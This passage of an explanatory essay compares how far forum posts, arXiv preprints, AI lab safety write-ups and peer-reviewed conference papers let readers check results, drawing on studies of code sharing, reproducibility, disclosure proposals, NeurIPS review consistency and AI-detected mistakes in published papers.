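Some LessWrong users think many forum posts should also be on arXiv, mostly because they would reach more readers there. Google Scholar indexes arXiv papers, and other researchers find them easier to cite. Citations then attract more readers, including some outside the alignment community who may give useful feedback. One user who used to write evidence summaries for governments and companies recalled that the summaries almost always left out anything missing from the academic indexes. The survey of 383 safety papers also left out forum posts. Researchers can also share an arXiv paper without seeming to belong to what one commenter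 called "a somewhat weird group".

Supporters also say that submitting to arXiv takes little effort. A mathematician with 28 arXiv papers had never had a problem with moderation and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. But his papers were already in LaTeX, the typesetting system that arXiv prefers. Forum authors have to convert their posts first, and one was paying about $200 to have it done. A LessWrong developer nearly finished a tool to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, but shelved it.

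Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, strongly favoured putting the forums' very best work on arXiv but warned against sending much else. As a rule of thumb, he said, a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go there. He said arXiv's moderators had told some professors that papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project would probably be rejected, so a paper might be turned down despite effort, a suitable topic and correct formatting. He advised using the standard layout of a big conference, which in his view ruled out exporting posts automatically. He also said technical work on deep learning should go in the machine learning, vision or language sections, not just the artificial intelligence section, and that conceptual and philosophical pieces probably belonged in Computers and Society.

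That last piece of advice is now harder to follow. Computers and Society is part of arXiv's computer science archive, which since October 2025 has accepted position papers only after peer review. The rule covers any conceptual piece that the moderators regard as a position paper.

Moderators have refused some serious forum work. They rejected an analysis of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, on the grounds that it was a blog post. They also rejected a book-length series on the safety of brain-like AI. Its author guessed that the reason was the single-column layout, the casual tone with funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. He put it on the Open Science Framework, another repository, instead.

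One commenter complained that arXiv's moderators are hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate. The safety researcher David Manheim replied that he had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble. Authors can appeal arXiv's decisions, contrary to the commenter's other complaint, but arXiv gives no feedback with the outcome.

Manheim has also helped turn several pieces of forum research into arXiv papers. One grew out of a post by Scott Garrabrant about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Another began as Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers. The third summarised a long project on modelling the risks of AI. Their estimates of how long the work took, partly from memory, are as follows.

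| Paper | Work before the conversion | Work on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours on the post, about 50 on comments and discussion | About 100 hours |
| Agent foundations | Under 20 hours writing the post | 89 hours logged by Rice, 20 to 60 more by Manheim |
| Modelling AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours on the whole project | A few dozen hours of paid editing |

Rice's post took under 20 hours to write because he had done most of the reading and thinking during the risk-modelling project. Converting it into a paper still took several times as long. arXiv accepted all three papers, and at least two of them began as posts that took far less than Hendrycks's 300 hours.

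The rewriting also changed the content. Manheim had disagreed with parts of Garrabrant's post, and the paper grew to cover those points. For the agent foundations paper, he said much of the time went on writing more, making figures and adding citations, which he considered valuable. He didn't see the same value in the more scholarly style or the struggle with LaTeX margins. The authors and their helpers, not arXiv's moderators, made these improvements. They went back over the work because they wanted a paper, but they could have made most of the additions to the posts.

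Manheim also regrets one of his arXiv papers, about "dynamic safety envelopes". He calls it poorly researched and says others had already superseded it without his knowing. arXiv accepted the paper, which never appeared on the forum.

### How much arXiv's gate adds

Suppose the probe team mistakenly tested its probe on the same arithmetic questions it had used for training. The 90% would then be weak evidence of how well the probe does on new questions. If the paper wrongly describes the test questions as new, neither an endorser nor a moderator can see the error. If it describes the test accurately, an attentive moderator might spot the flaw, but arXiv's rules don't require moderators to look for it. LessWrong's administrators would be no more likely to find it. So when the experiment is finished and the write-up is tidy, an arXiv preprint has been checked for correctness hardly more than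 a forum post.

arXiv does select its papers, and that may make the average preprint better than the average post. It keeps out half-finished ideas and very short notes, and the work of producing a paper discourages people who aren't serious. How much better is hard to estimate. The refused grokking analysis and Manheim's regretted paper show that moderators err in both directions, but two cases don't give an error rate. Part of the difference would also disappear in a like-for-like comparison with posts that report a result.

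The gap in checking is much wider for arguments than for experiments. arXiv's computer science section now accepts position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere, while the same argument could appear on the Alignment Forum before anyone but its author has read it.

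## What each kind of document lets a reader verify

If the probe team had published its lists of training and test questions, a reader could quickly spot the reused ones. Such lists are artefacts, a term that covers the code, data, prompts, model weights and protocols needed to rerun a result. For the probe, the artefacts would include the questions, the code that trains and tests the probe, and the weights of the small language model. Without the weights, a reader has to train the language model again and may get one that makes different errors.

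Neither arXiv nor LessWrong requires authors to publish their data or code, and the big conferences mostly just encourage it. The NeurIPS author checklist, reproduced at the end of *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), includes a question on whether the paper gives open access to its data and code, and authors may answer "No". Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

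### How many conference papers come with code

Estimates for 2024 range from about 20% to 69% of accepted papers. The people counting looked in different places, and only some followed the links they found.

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Paper2Code*. They searched the abstracts of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for an address on GitHub, where many researchers keep their code. On average, 19.5% of the abstracts had one.

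Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, put the share at about half for the same three conferences. They extracted every web address from the full text of the papers and had a language model pick the one most likely to hold each paper's own code. Then they tried to download the repository (the folder of code at that address) and had the model check its contents. Their 2024 figures for the three conferences add up to the following.

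| Step | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,967 | 100% |
| The model picked out a likely code link | 7,482 | 83% |
| The repository downloaded successfully | 5,564 | 62% |
| The repository held training or test code | 4,405 | 49% |
| The authors supplied the trained model's weights | 1,755 | 20% |

Some of the 7,482 links led to other people's tools, but most of the failed downloads came from addresses that no longer worked or never had. Other repositories contained only a short description, sometimes with a promise that the code was coming soon. Most authors who release code don't put the link in the abstract, so a search of abstracts finds few of the links.

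The highest figure is from Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at the same three conferences plus AAAI and IJCAI, which cover artificial intelligence more broadly. Among the papers reporting experiments, the share that mentioned a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both a code link and an open dataset rose from 11% to 64%. They didn't test the links, so papers with dead links still counted as having open code.

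The 49% figure is the most useful of these numbers for a reader who wants to run something. Hicsonmez and colleagues compared the language model's answers with a human check of 100 papers and found that the model tended to overcount, so the figure may be slightly too high.

Code sharing at the three machine learning conferences they studied seems to have levelled off at around half. Between 2024 and 2025, it fell by only one or two percentage points at ICLR and NeurIPS and rose slightly at ICML, from 43.7% to 44.5%. It fell more at ICCV, a vision conference held every other year, from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. They also report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences in their study, including two in computer vision, but their own tables don't quite support this.

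### What a reader can do with the code

Code doesn't guarantee that a reader will get the same result. The repository may differ from the method in the paper, or lack a processing step that produced the best score. It can also reveal mistakes that aren't apparent from the text, such as a model trained partly on its test data. Hicsonmez and colleagues report seeing all of these problems in their field.

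Readers can still check some results when the code is missing. In 2019 Edward Raff reported trying to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that he succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant that at least 75% of a paper's claims held up. When the original authors helped, the rate was 85%. Clear writing, including implementation details and informative pseudocode, was the best predictor of success.

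Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the experimental papers from 2024 are reproducible, but the closeness to Raff's figure is a coincidence. They didn't rerun any of the papers. They took success rates from an earlier replication study, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data only, and applied them to the shares of each kind in 2024:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

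The remaining 9% of papers used private data and add nothing to the total. The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% from five in fifteen. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97% for the first rate and from about 15% to 58% for the second. The claim that 64% of papers are reproducible is therefore much less certain than the growth in shared code and data, which is well documented.

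### Forum posts and preprints

These counts all cover accepted conference papers, so they overstate how much a reader gets with an unreviewed preprint. Authors often add code after acceptance. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that 36% of the papers submitted to ICML 2019 came with code, compared with 67% of the final versions of accepted papers. The figures for NeurIPS that year were 40% and 74%.

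Part of that rise could come from reviewers preferring papers with code. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) cites another count for ICML 2019, which covers only accepted papers. Of these, 43% had code when they were submitted, and 64% had it in their final versions. So most of the rise came from authors adding code to papers that were accepted.

These older percentages aren't comparable with those for 2024, and some may come from what authors reported. In language processing, authors reported code links for 47.5% of accepted papers, but *Reproducibility in NLP* estimates that only about 33% had them.

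A forum post that reports an experiment should therefore be compared with something like the 43%. A post can link to a repository as easily as a preprint can, and a reader who finds no link can ask for one in the comments. But none of the counts includes posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so they don't give a rate for forum posts.

Someone could estimate that rate by applying the steps in the table to a sample of posts and a sample of preprints from the same months. They would have to leave out conceptual posts, which have no code to release, just as Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers. With 100 documents of each kind and rates around 40%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

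Accepted safety papers would be easier to study. One team has labelled the ones at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and Hicsonmez and colleagues recorded which papers at the same conferences from 2021 to 2025 had code. Matching the two lists would show whether accepted safety papers come with code less often than other accepted papers.

### Ten alignment papers

In his pilot study, Navaie marked each of ten alignment papers yes or no on five practices, including independent verification. Four papers were on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) or safety evaluation (testing whether it does), two on the internal workings of models, and one on robustness.

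| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| States residual risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

To count as stating residual risk, the nine papers needed only a substantive discussion of their limitations, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar. All four papers with worst-case results were about red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness, where such testing is the subject of the research.

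He treats the zero for independent verification as the most informative result. The upper limit beside it comes from the Wilson method, which keeps every true rate *p* that is compatible with the observed rate. A rate is compatible if the observed one lies within *z* standard errors of it. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When the observed rate is zero, the condition is

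*p* ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides, dividing by *p* and rearranging gives

*p* ≤ *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) = 3.8416/13.8416 = 27.8%

If the ten papers are a fair sample, probably fewer than a third of alignment papers report independent verification. But it could still be fairly common, because if one paper in five reported an outside check, a sample of ten would include no such paper about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers with an outside second coder. Even if it found none in 30, the upper limit on the share of papers reporting a check would be 11.4%.

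The interval also covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for mistakes by the single coder.

A bigger problem is that the marker leaves out any check made after publication. A paper scored a yes if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. A paper reporting a new result can rarely cite a replication of it, because other teams usually haven't seen the result yet. Most mainstream papers would probably score a no as well.

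The pilot had no mainstream papers for comparison, but a 2019 NeurIPS challenge gives some idea of what a normal rate might be. Outsiders tried to reproduce accepted papers, and the challenge covered 173 of 1,427, or 12%, by Hicsonmez and colleagues' count. Because it was an organised effort and counted checks made after acceptance, its rate should be higher than the one from Navaie's marker. Even if 12% of alignment papers reported an outside check, there would be a more than one in four chance that a sample of ten included none of them.

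The transparency result looks like better evidence of a gap, but the alignment and mainstream papers were held to different standards. One alignment paper in ten passed, with the pilot's interval reaching 40%, while 64% of mainstream papers had a code link and open data. Navaie's standard is stricter. Under the scoring guide in the same work, a paper earns full marks for transparency if it releases enough code, data and evaluation material for meaningful scrutiny, or explains in detail what it withholds and why. A stricter test could lower the mainstream score a lot. For example, only about 20% of papers at the three machine learning conferences came with trained weights in 2024, which is well inside the pilot's interval.

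### Lab write-ups and company releases

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in most of machine learning, the more a claim matters, the more its authors have to disclose. They argue that this relationship is often reversed for the most capable models, and call the reversal an "evidential inversion". A company's claim that a model is safe enough to release can affect regulation and millions of users, yet outsiders usually can't rerun the tests behind it.

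Suppose a company reports that a red team found no sign that its model helps people build weapons beyond some danger threshold. To evaluate this, a reader needs the testing protocol, the scope of the test set, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that companies almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. To evaluate a claim that training cut toxic outputs by 80%, a reader would need the original model and the scoring system used in training, but companies almost never release the scoring system.

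One set of ratings lists reproducibility as high for standard image-recognition results, moderate for capability benchmarks, low for safety benchmarks, minimal for red-team summaries and near zero for a company's overall conclusions about risk. The raters based these on their own judgement, not on a count of documents.

Both the kind of claim and who makes it also change along the scale. The top covers results that academics can publish with code, weights and a fixed test set, and the bottom covers companies' conclusions about models they keep private. A like-for-like comparison would compare a company's safety claims with its own capability claims.

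The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, scored AI developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100. Six developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. No major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

These scores reflect capability releases at least as much as safety. Overlap between training and test data, the probe team's mistake on a larger scale, can inflate any benchmark score a company advertises. If a company doesn't disclose the overlap, readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. The index therefore supports the complaint that companies disclose too little, but it doesn't show that they disclose less about safety than about capabilities.

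Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles, and two of the papers fit this comparison. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a company release that Navaie files under safety evaluation, got zero for transparency, independent verification and looking after its artefacts. Anthropic's 2021 lab write-up on how transformers work internally got one on all three. A one for verification means strong internal checks but no documented outside check. Anthropic's safety write-up was the more open of the two, but two documents that Navaie chose for illustration can't establish a pattern.

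Coakley and colleagues compared conference papers that had at least one industry author with papers by academics alone and found no systematic difference in how well the two groups documented their work. Since 2018 the industry papers have been slightly better documented. But the number of industry papers has fallen from its peak, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mostly the work they don't mind sharing. Readers have more difficulty verifying what companies publish outside conferences.

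A safety claim can be harder to check than a capability claim, even when a company is equally secretive about both. An outsider with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it and compare the scores with the company's. Red-team prompts about weapons may be too dangerous to publish, in which case a reader can't repeat the test even with full access to the model.

Second, many safety claims are about something a model doesn't do. One good demonstration shows that a model can write a working exploit, but a test that finds no dangerous answers doesn't rule out rare ones. Suppose a company tries 2,400 dangerous prompts and the model refuses them all. The Wilson formula then gives an upper limit of 3.8416/2,403.8416, or 0.16%, on the share of such prompts the model would answer. If users sent a million of them, the model could still answer about 1,600. That calculation assumes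 that the test prompts resemble the ones real users would send, which a reader can't judge without seeing the test prompts.

Outside evaluators can make up for some of this. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

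Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When companies grant deeper access, the contract terms are seldom public, and the company can influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. An evaluation by another organisation can therefore be less independent than its authorship suggests.

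### Two proposals for stricter disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require an inventory of safety claims with any paper arguing that a highly capable model is safe enough. For each claim, the authors would describe the model version they tested and the test conditions, then place the claim in one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
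|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The same material to a confidential panel, and a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never a case for releasing a model |

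The controlled tier addresses much of the objection that some safety tests are too dangerous to share, since ethics boards and security teams already review sensitive material in confidence. Another objection is that reviewers who know enough about these models often have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit the panel to unaffiliated academics, staff of government AI safety institutes and some independent evaluators, with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest.

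The objection that companies can publish elsewhere is harder to answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, which may be true for a new training method. But a system card accompanies a product, and a company doesn't need to send it to a conference. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers a year, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work. The proposal would make safety papers at NeurIPS easier to check but leave most lab write-ups as they are.

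The first year would consist only of extra checklist questions, and checklists have a mixed record. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven kinds of documentation at five conferences. Only 15 of the 35 resulting trends rose faster after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guidance, no more than chance would produce. This doesn't prove that the checklists were useless, because some practices were already common and had little room to grow. Reporting of the hardware used did rise faster, especially at NeurIPS. A checklist may work best for facts that, unlike a company's red-team protocol, authors have to hand and don't mind sharing.

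Navaie proposes a broader code for safety research, with eight principles: transparency, full reporting, claims proportionate to the evidence, independent verification, care of artefacts, red-teaming, accounting for uncertainty, and clarity about which decisions a result can support. Like the NeurIPS proposal, it allows secrecy. Authors could redact material, share it only with vetted outsiders or delay its release, if they recorded what they withheld and why.

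The requirements would be stricter when the stakes are higher. For exploratory work, including many forum posts, authors would only have to label conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would have to be independently replicated or tested by outsiders trying to disprove it. Anyone using a result to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

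Navaie acknowledges that a lab adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. He suggests that conferences make the rules a condition of acceptance, and that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. He also expects some authors to comply only superficially, and would choose claims for outside verification by lottery so that nobody could predict the selection. Small teams would find the paperwork hardest, so he wants funding and shared testing tools for them.

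No one knows whether the code would make research more reliable. Navaie proposes comparing papers that follow such practices with papers that don't, to see which hold up better, but that study hasn't been done. He scored eight papers, mainly to test whether people could apply the scoring guide, and a second coder checked three of them. He writes in his summary that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the averages in his table are 0.75 to 1 out of 2 for three of the four groups.

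Both proposals assume that disclosure, public or confidential, will let someone judge a claim. Brundage and colleagues think that transparency alone isn't enough to judge claims about the most capable systems, because many details should stay confidential and a safety claim may depend on how a company secures its models or uses them internally, which no paper covers. They propose that independent auditors examine the whole company, with access to non-public information. Their two highest levels of assurance aren't yet feasible, and at the lower levels auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

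For ordinary machine learning papers, Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a check that takes much less work. Authors would submit their experiment logs, the model's raw outputs and the short program that turns those outputs into a score. One reviewer would run the program and check whether the result matches the paper's. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short program took them about five minutes and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. The check would catch errors in calculating or reporting a score, but authors could still fake the outputs, and it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a model had seen its test questions in training. People who publish on forums could attach the same files to their posts, even though no conference requires it.

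## What conference review catches and misses

At a conference, unlike on arXiv or LessWrong, the organisers assign reviewers to read the probe paper. The reviewers may notice that the team tested its probe on the questions used to train it, but that depends mostly on what the paper includes and how closely they check it.

### From submission to decision

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the NeurIPS programme in 2021. Their paper *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) describes how the conference handled 9,122 submissions that year. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers did most of the reading.

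| Step at NeurIPS 2021 | What people did | How it could expose a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, after 28 May | Area chairs recommended reviewers for each paper | A reviewer who knows the method may know its usual pitfalls |
| Reports, by 3 August | Reviewers read the paper, commented and scored it | A reviewer may spot the error or ask for a test that reveals it |
| Author response, one week | Authors answered the reports | Authors may find the error while checking a reviewer's point |
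| Discussion, from 10 August | Reviewers, area chair and authors exchanged comments | A reviewer who has found an error can convince the others |
| Decision, by 28 September | The area chair made a recommendation, senior area chairs compared standards, and the programme chairs had the final say | The chairs can reject a paper over an error that someone has found |

What conference review catches depends almost entirely on the reviewers' reports. On the NeurIPS form, reviewers commented on a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, scored it from 1 to 10 and stated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could complete the form honestly without verifying anything. A reviewer who chose level 3 was "fairly confident", but the description of that level included "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Only level 5 was for reviewers who had checked those details carefully.

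Reviewers pay attention to experiments. Wang and colleagues searched ICLR reviews for sentences containing keywords for novelty, motivation, experiments, related work or presentation. About two thirds of those sentences concerned experiments, though the keywords for experiments included common words such as "data" and "results". The reviews averaged 369 words, which leaves little room to go through a long paper in detail.

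A careful reviewer has a good chance of noticing the reused questions if the team describes them accurately. Even if the team calls them new, a reviewer who doesn't suspect the error could expose it by asking the team to test the probe on harder sums. The 90% might then fall sharply, and the team would have to find out why.

Such a request only works if reviewers follow it up. *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reviewers at ICLR from 2019 to 2025 did not reply after the authors had responded.

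### The same papers, reviewed twice

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 its programme chairs randomly chose 170 of 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the committees.

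| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement between committees | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee would have reversed | 49% | 51% |

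The random figure for 2021 assumes that two committees each accept papers at random at the average acceptance rate of 22.7%. They would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of the papers, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often, but their rate was closer to the random figure than to zero.

The last row looks worse than the disagreement rate because most submissions were rejected by both committees, which counts as agreement. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common. If NeurIPS had rerun its review with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected.

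Many of these papers were borderline. Area chairs marked decisions they thought could go the other way, and counting those as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But in 24 cases, every member of one committee wanted to accept the paper and every member of the other wanted to reject it. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 for oral or spotlight presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

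Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own view of this paper

The variance was 1.28 for the part of the score that reviewers share, 0.24 for leniency, and 1.27 for personal opinion that a second reviewer wouldn't share. After correcting for leniency, the shared part accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores. Under this model, the two committees' scores should have a correlation of 0.50, and the actual figure was 0.55.

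Discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees. In 2021 the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end.

Nobody has published a repeat of the experiment since, but others have used ICLR's public scores to estimate what a repeat would find. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) simulated a second review and found that the chance of an accepted paper being accepted again fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. His method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the true figure was 26.6% among papers that reached a decision, so his ICLR estimates are probably somewhat low as well. One likely reason is that reviewers see each other's comments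 before finalizing their scores, and his model attributes the resulting agreement to the paper's quality.

Conference review therefore doesn't reliably keep rejected papers from being published. A second committee in 2021 would have accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected, and authors can submit again elsewhere. A paper with a 15% chance at each conference would have a 48% chance of being accepted at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.85⁴). According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, other high-quality venues eventually published more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014.

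### Disagreement and error detection

None of these percentages shows how often reviewers find mistakes. Suppose that 100 otherwise good submissions each contain a serious error, and that a committee notices the error, and rejects the paper, in a proportion *d* of cases. Two independent committees would then disagree on

2*d*(1 − *d*)

of the papers. If each committee catches one error in ten, they disagree on 18 papers out of 100. They also disagree on 18 if each catches nine in ten. Committees that never notice an error at all would agree on every paper. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point with committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, which would be perfectly consistent and wrong.

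Most disagreements in 2021 had little to do with errors. The organisers asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers why the decisions differed, and got answers about 99 of the papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, chairs stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because only one committee had found a problem, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work, but the organisers don't say how many.

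In the experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee had accepted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The chairs rejected four papers on those grounds, all of which the other committee had accepted. NeurIPS eventually accepted two more papers after the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

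Four is about 1.3% of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted. The true share with a fatal flaw could be much higher, because the count leaves out every flaw that both committees missed. To measure error detection properly, someone would have to plant known errors in submissions and count how many the reviewers find.

### What authors and readers get from review

The surest benefit of conference review is that strangers read the paper. At NeurIPS 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first received them. That includes papers by unknown authors and papers on unfashionable topics.

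Reviewers also seem to recognise weak papers. Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and citations for 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. But among 680 rejected papers that they traced, those with lower scores had fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention, though, and a paper with a false result can also be widely cited.

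Some of the benefit of review comes from revision. Wang and colleagues found that reviewers who liked a paper overall still tended to suggest improvements to its experiments and its discussion of earlier work. An author who wants the paper accepted has a strong reason to run the experiments reviewers ask for.

Tran and colleagues found weak evidence that revising papers after rejection improves them. In each of the four years they studied, papers that had been online for more than three months before ICLR's deadline had higher scores and acceptance rates than newer ones. Many of the older papers had probably been rejected elsewhere, and their authors may have improved them in response. But authors may also have given up on their weaker papers, which would raise the average even if no paper improved.

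OpenReview also keeps a record of the review process, including the authors' responses and the area chair's reasoning. ICLR's record covers rejected papers too, while NeurIPS lets a rejected paper's authors decide whether to release its reviews. A reader of the published probe paper could check whether any reviewer asked where the test questions came from. Lab write-ups rarely have such a record.

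### Mistakes in accepted papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched directly for mistakes in 2,500 published papers, chosen at random from ICLR, NeurIPS and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty steps in a proof, miscalculated tables and references to the wrong figure. It then went over its list to remove false alarms and mark potentially substantive mistakes, meaning ones that could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader.

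| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% |
| All | 2,500 | 4.66 | 27.2% |

The model flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the papers, or 99.2%. Of the mistakes it flagged, 54.0% were in mathematics, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. The differences between venues are hard to interpret, partly because the ICLR sample goes back further and older papers had fewer flags.

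Most of the mistakes were minor. One paper, for example, gave 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Some mistakes were serious. A paper at ICLR 2018 described a dataset of about 300,000 pairs as having 30 million. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

A paper at ICLR 2021 contained a false theorem about a neural network that turns a graph, a set of linked nodes, into a numerical representation. The theorem stated that under certain conditions two different graphs always get different representations. Bianchi and colleagues disproved it with two graphs, each consisting of two unconnected nodes. The nodes have the values 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. The network they chose swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then pools the old and new values. The first graph gives 0, 2, 1, 3 and the second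 gives 1, 3, 0, 2. The order doesn't matter, so both graphs get the same representation. A reviewer could have checked this by hand, but only after coming to doubt the theorem.

To estimate GPT-5's precision, Bianchi and colleagues themselves checked all 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Some false alarms came from the software that converts pages into text. In one paper, it dropped a square root sign, so GPT-5 flagged a correct formula as wrong.

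To measure how many mistakes the model missed, they also made three copies of each of five of their own papers and planted six mistakes in every copy. The model found an average of 60% of the 90 planted mistakes over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

These two rates allow a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper. Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the share found (the recall) adds the mistakes that the model missed:

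4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

With 90 planted mistakes, chance alone means the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. That range gives 5.5 to 7.8 mistakes per paper.

The samples also differ from the papers the estimate covers. All 60 papers in the precision check had at least one potentially substantive flag, and precision may differ in papers without one. The planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than real ones. The authors and at least a few reviewers had already missed the real mistakes in these papers, so those mistakes may be hard to find. If so, the model probably missed more than 40% of them, and 6.5 is too low.

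The percentages for potentially substantive mistakes are even less certain, because people disagree about what counts as substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model labelled 76 substantive and the human checkers labelled 86, but both gave that label to only 62.

The study can't show how many mistakes reviewers removed, because Bianchi and colleagues didn't examine rejected papers, unreviewed preprints or the original submissions of the papers they checked. The published papers would look the same whether the submissions had averaged ten mistakes and reviewers caught a third or more of them, or had averaged seven and reviewers caught hardly any.

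ICLR's archive of rejected papers would make that comparison fairly easy. The check costs less than $0.50 per paper, so running it on a thousand rejected papers, and on a thousand each of forum posts and preprints that report experiments, would cost under $1,500. Documents with more mathematics would probably get more flags, so a fair comparison would have to match documents by length and type.

The check would also miss some kinds of false results. Bianchi and colleagues told the model not to judge experimental design, so it might not flag the reused test questions even if the probe paper disclosed them.

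### More submissions and less experienced reviewers

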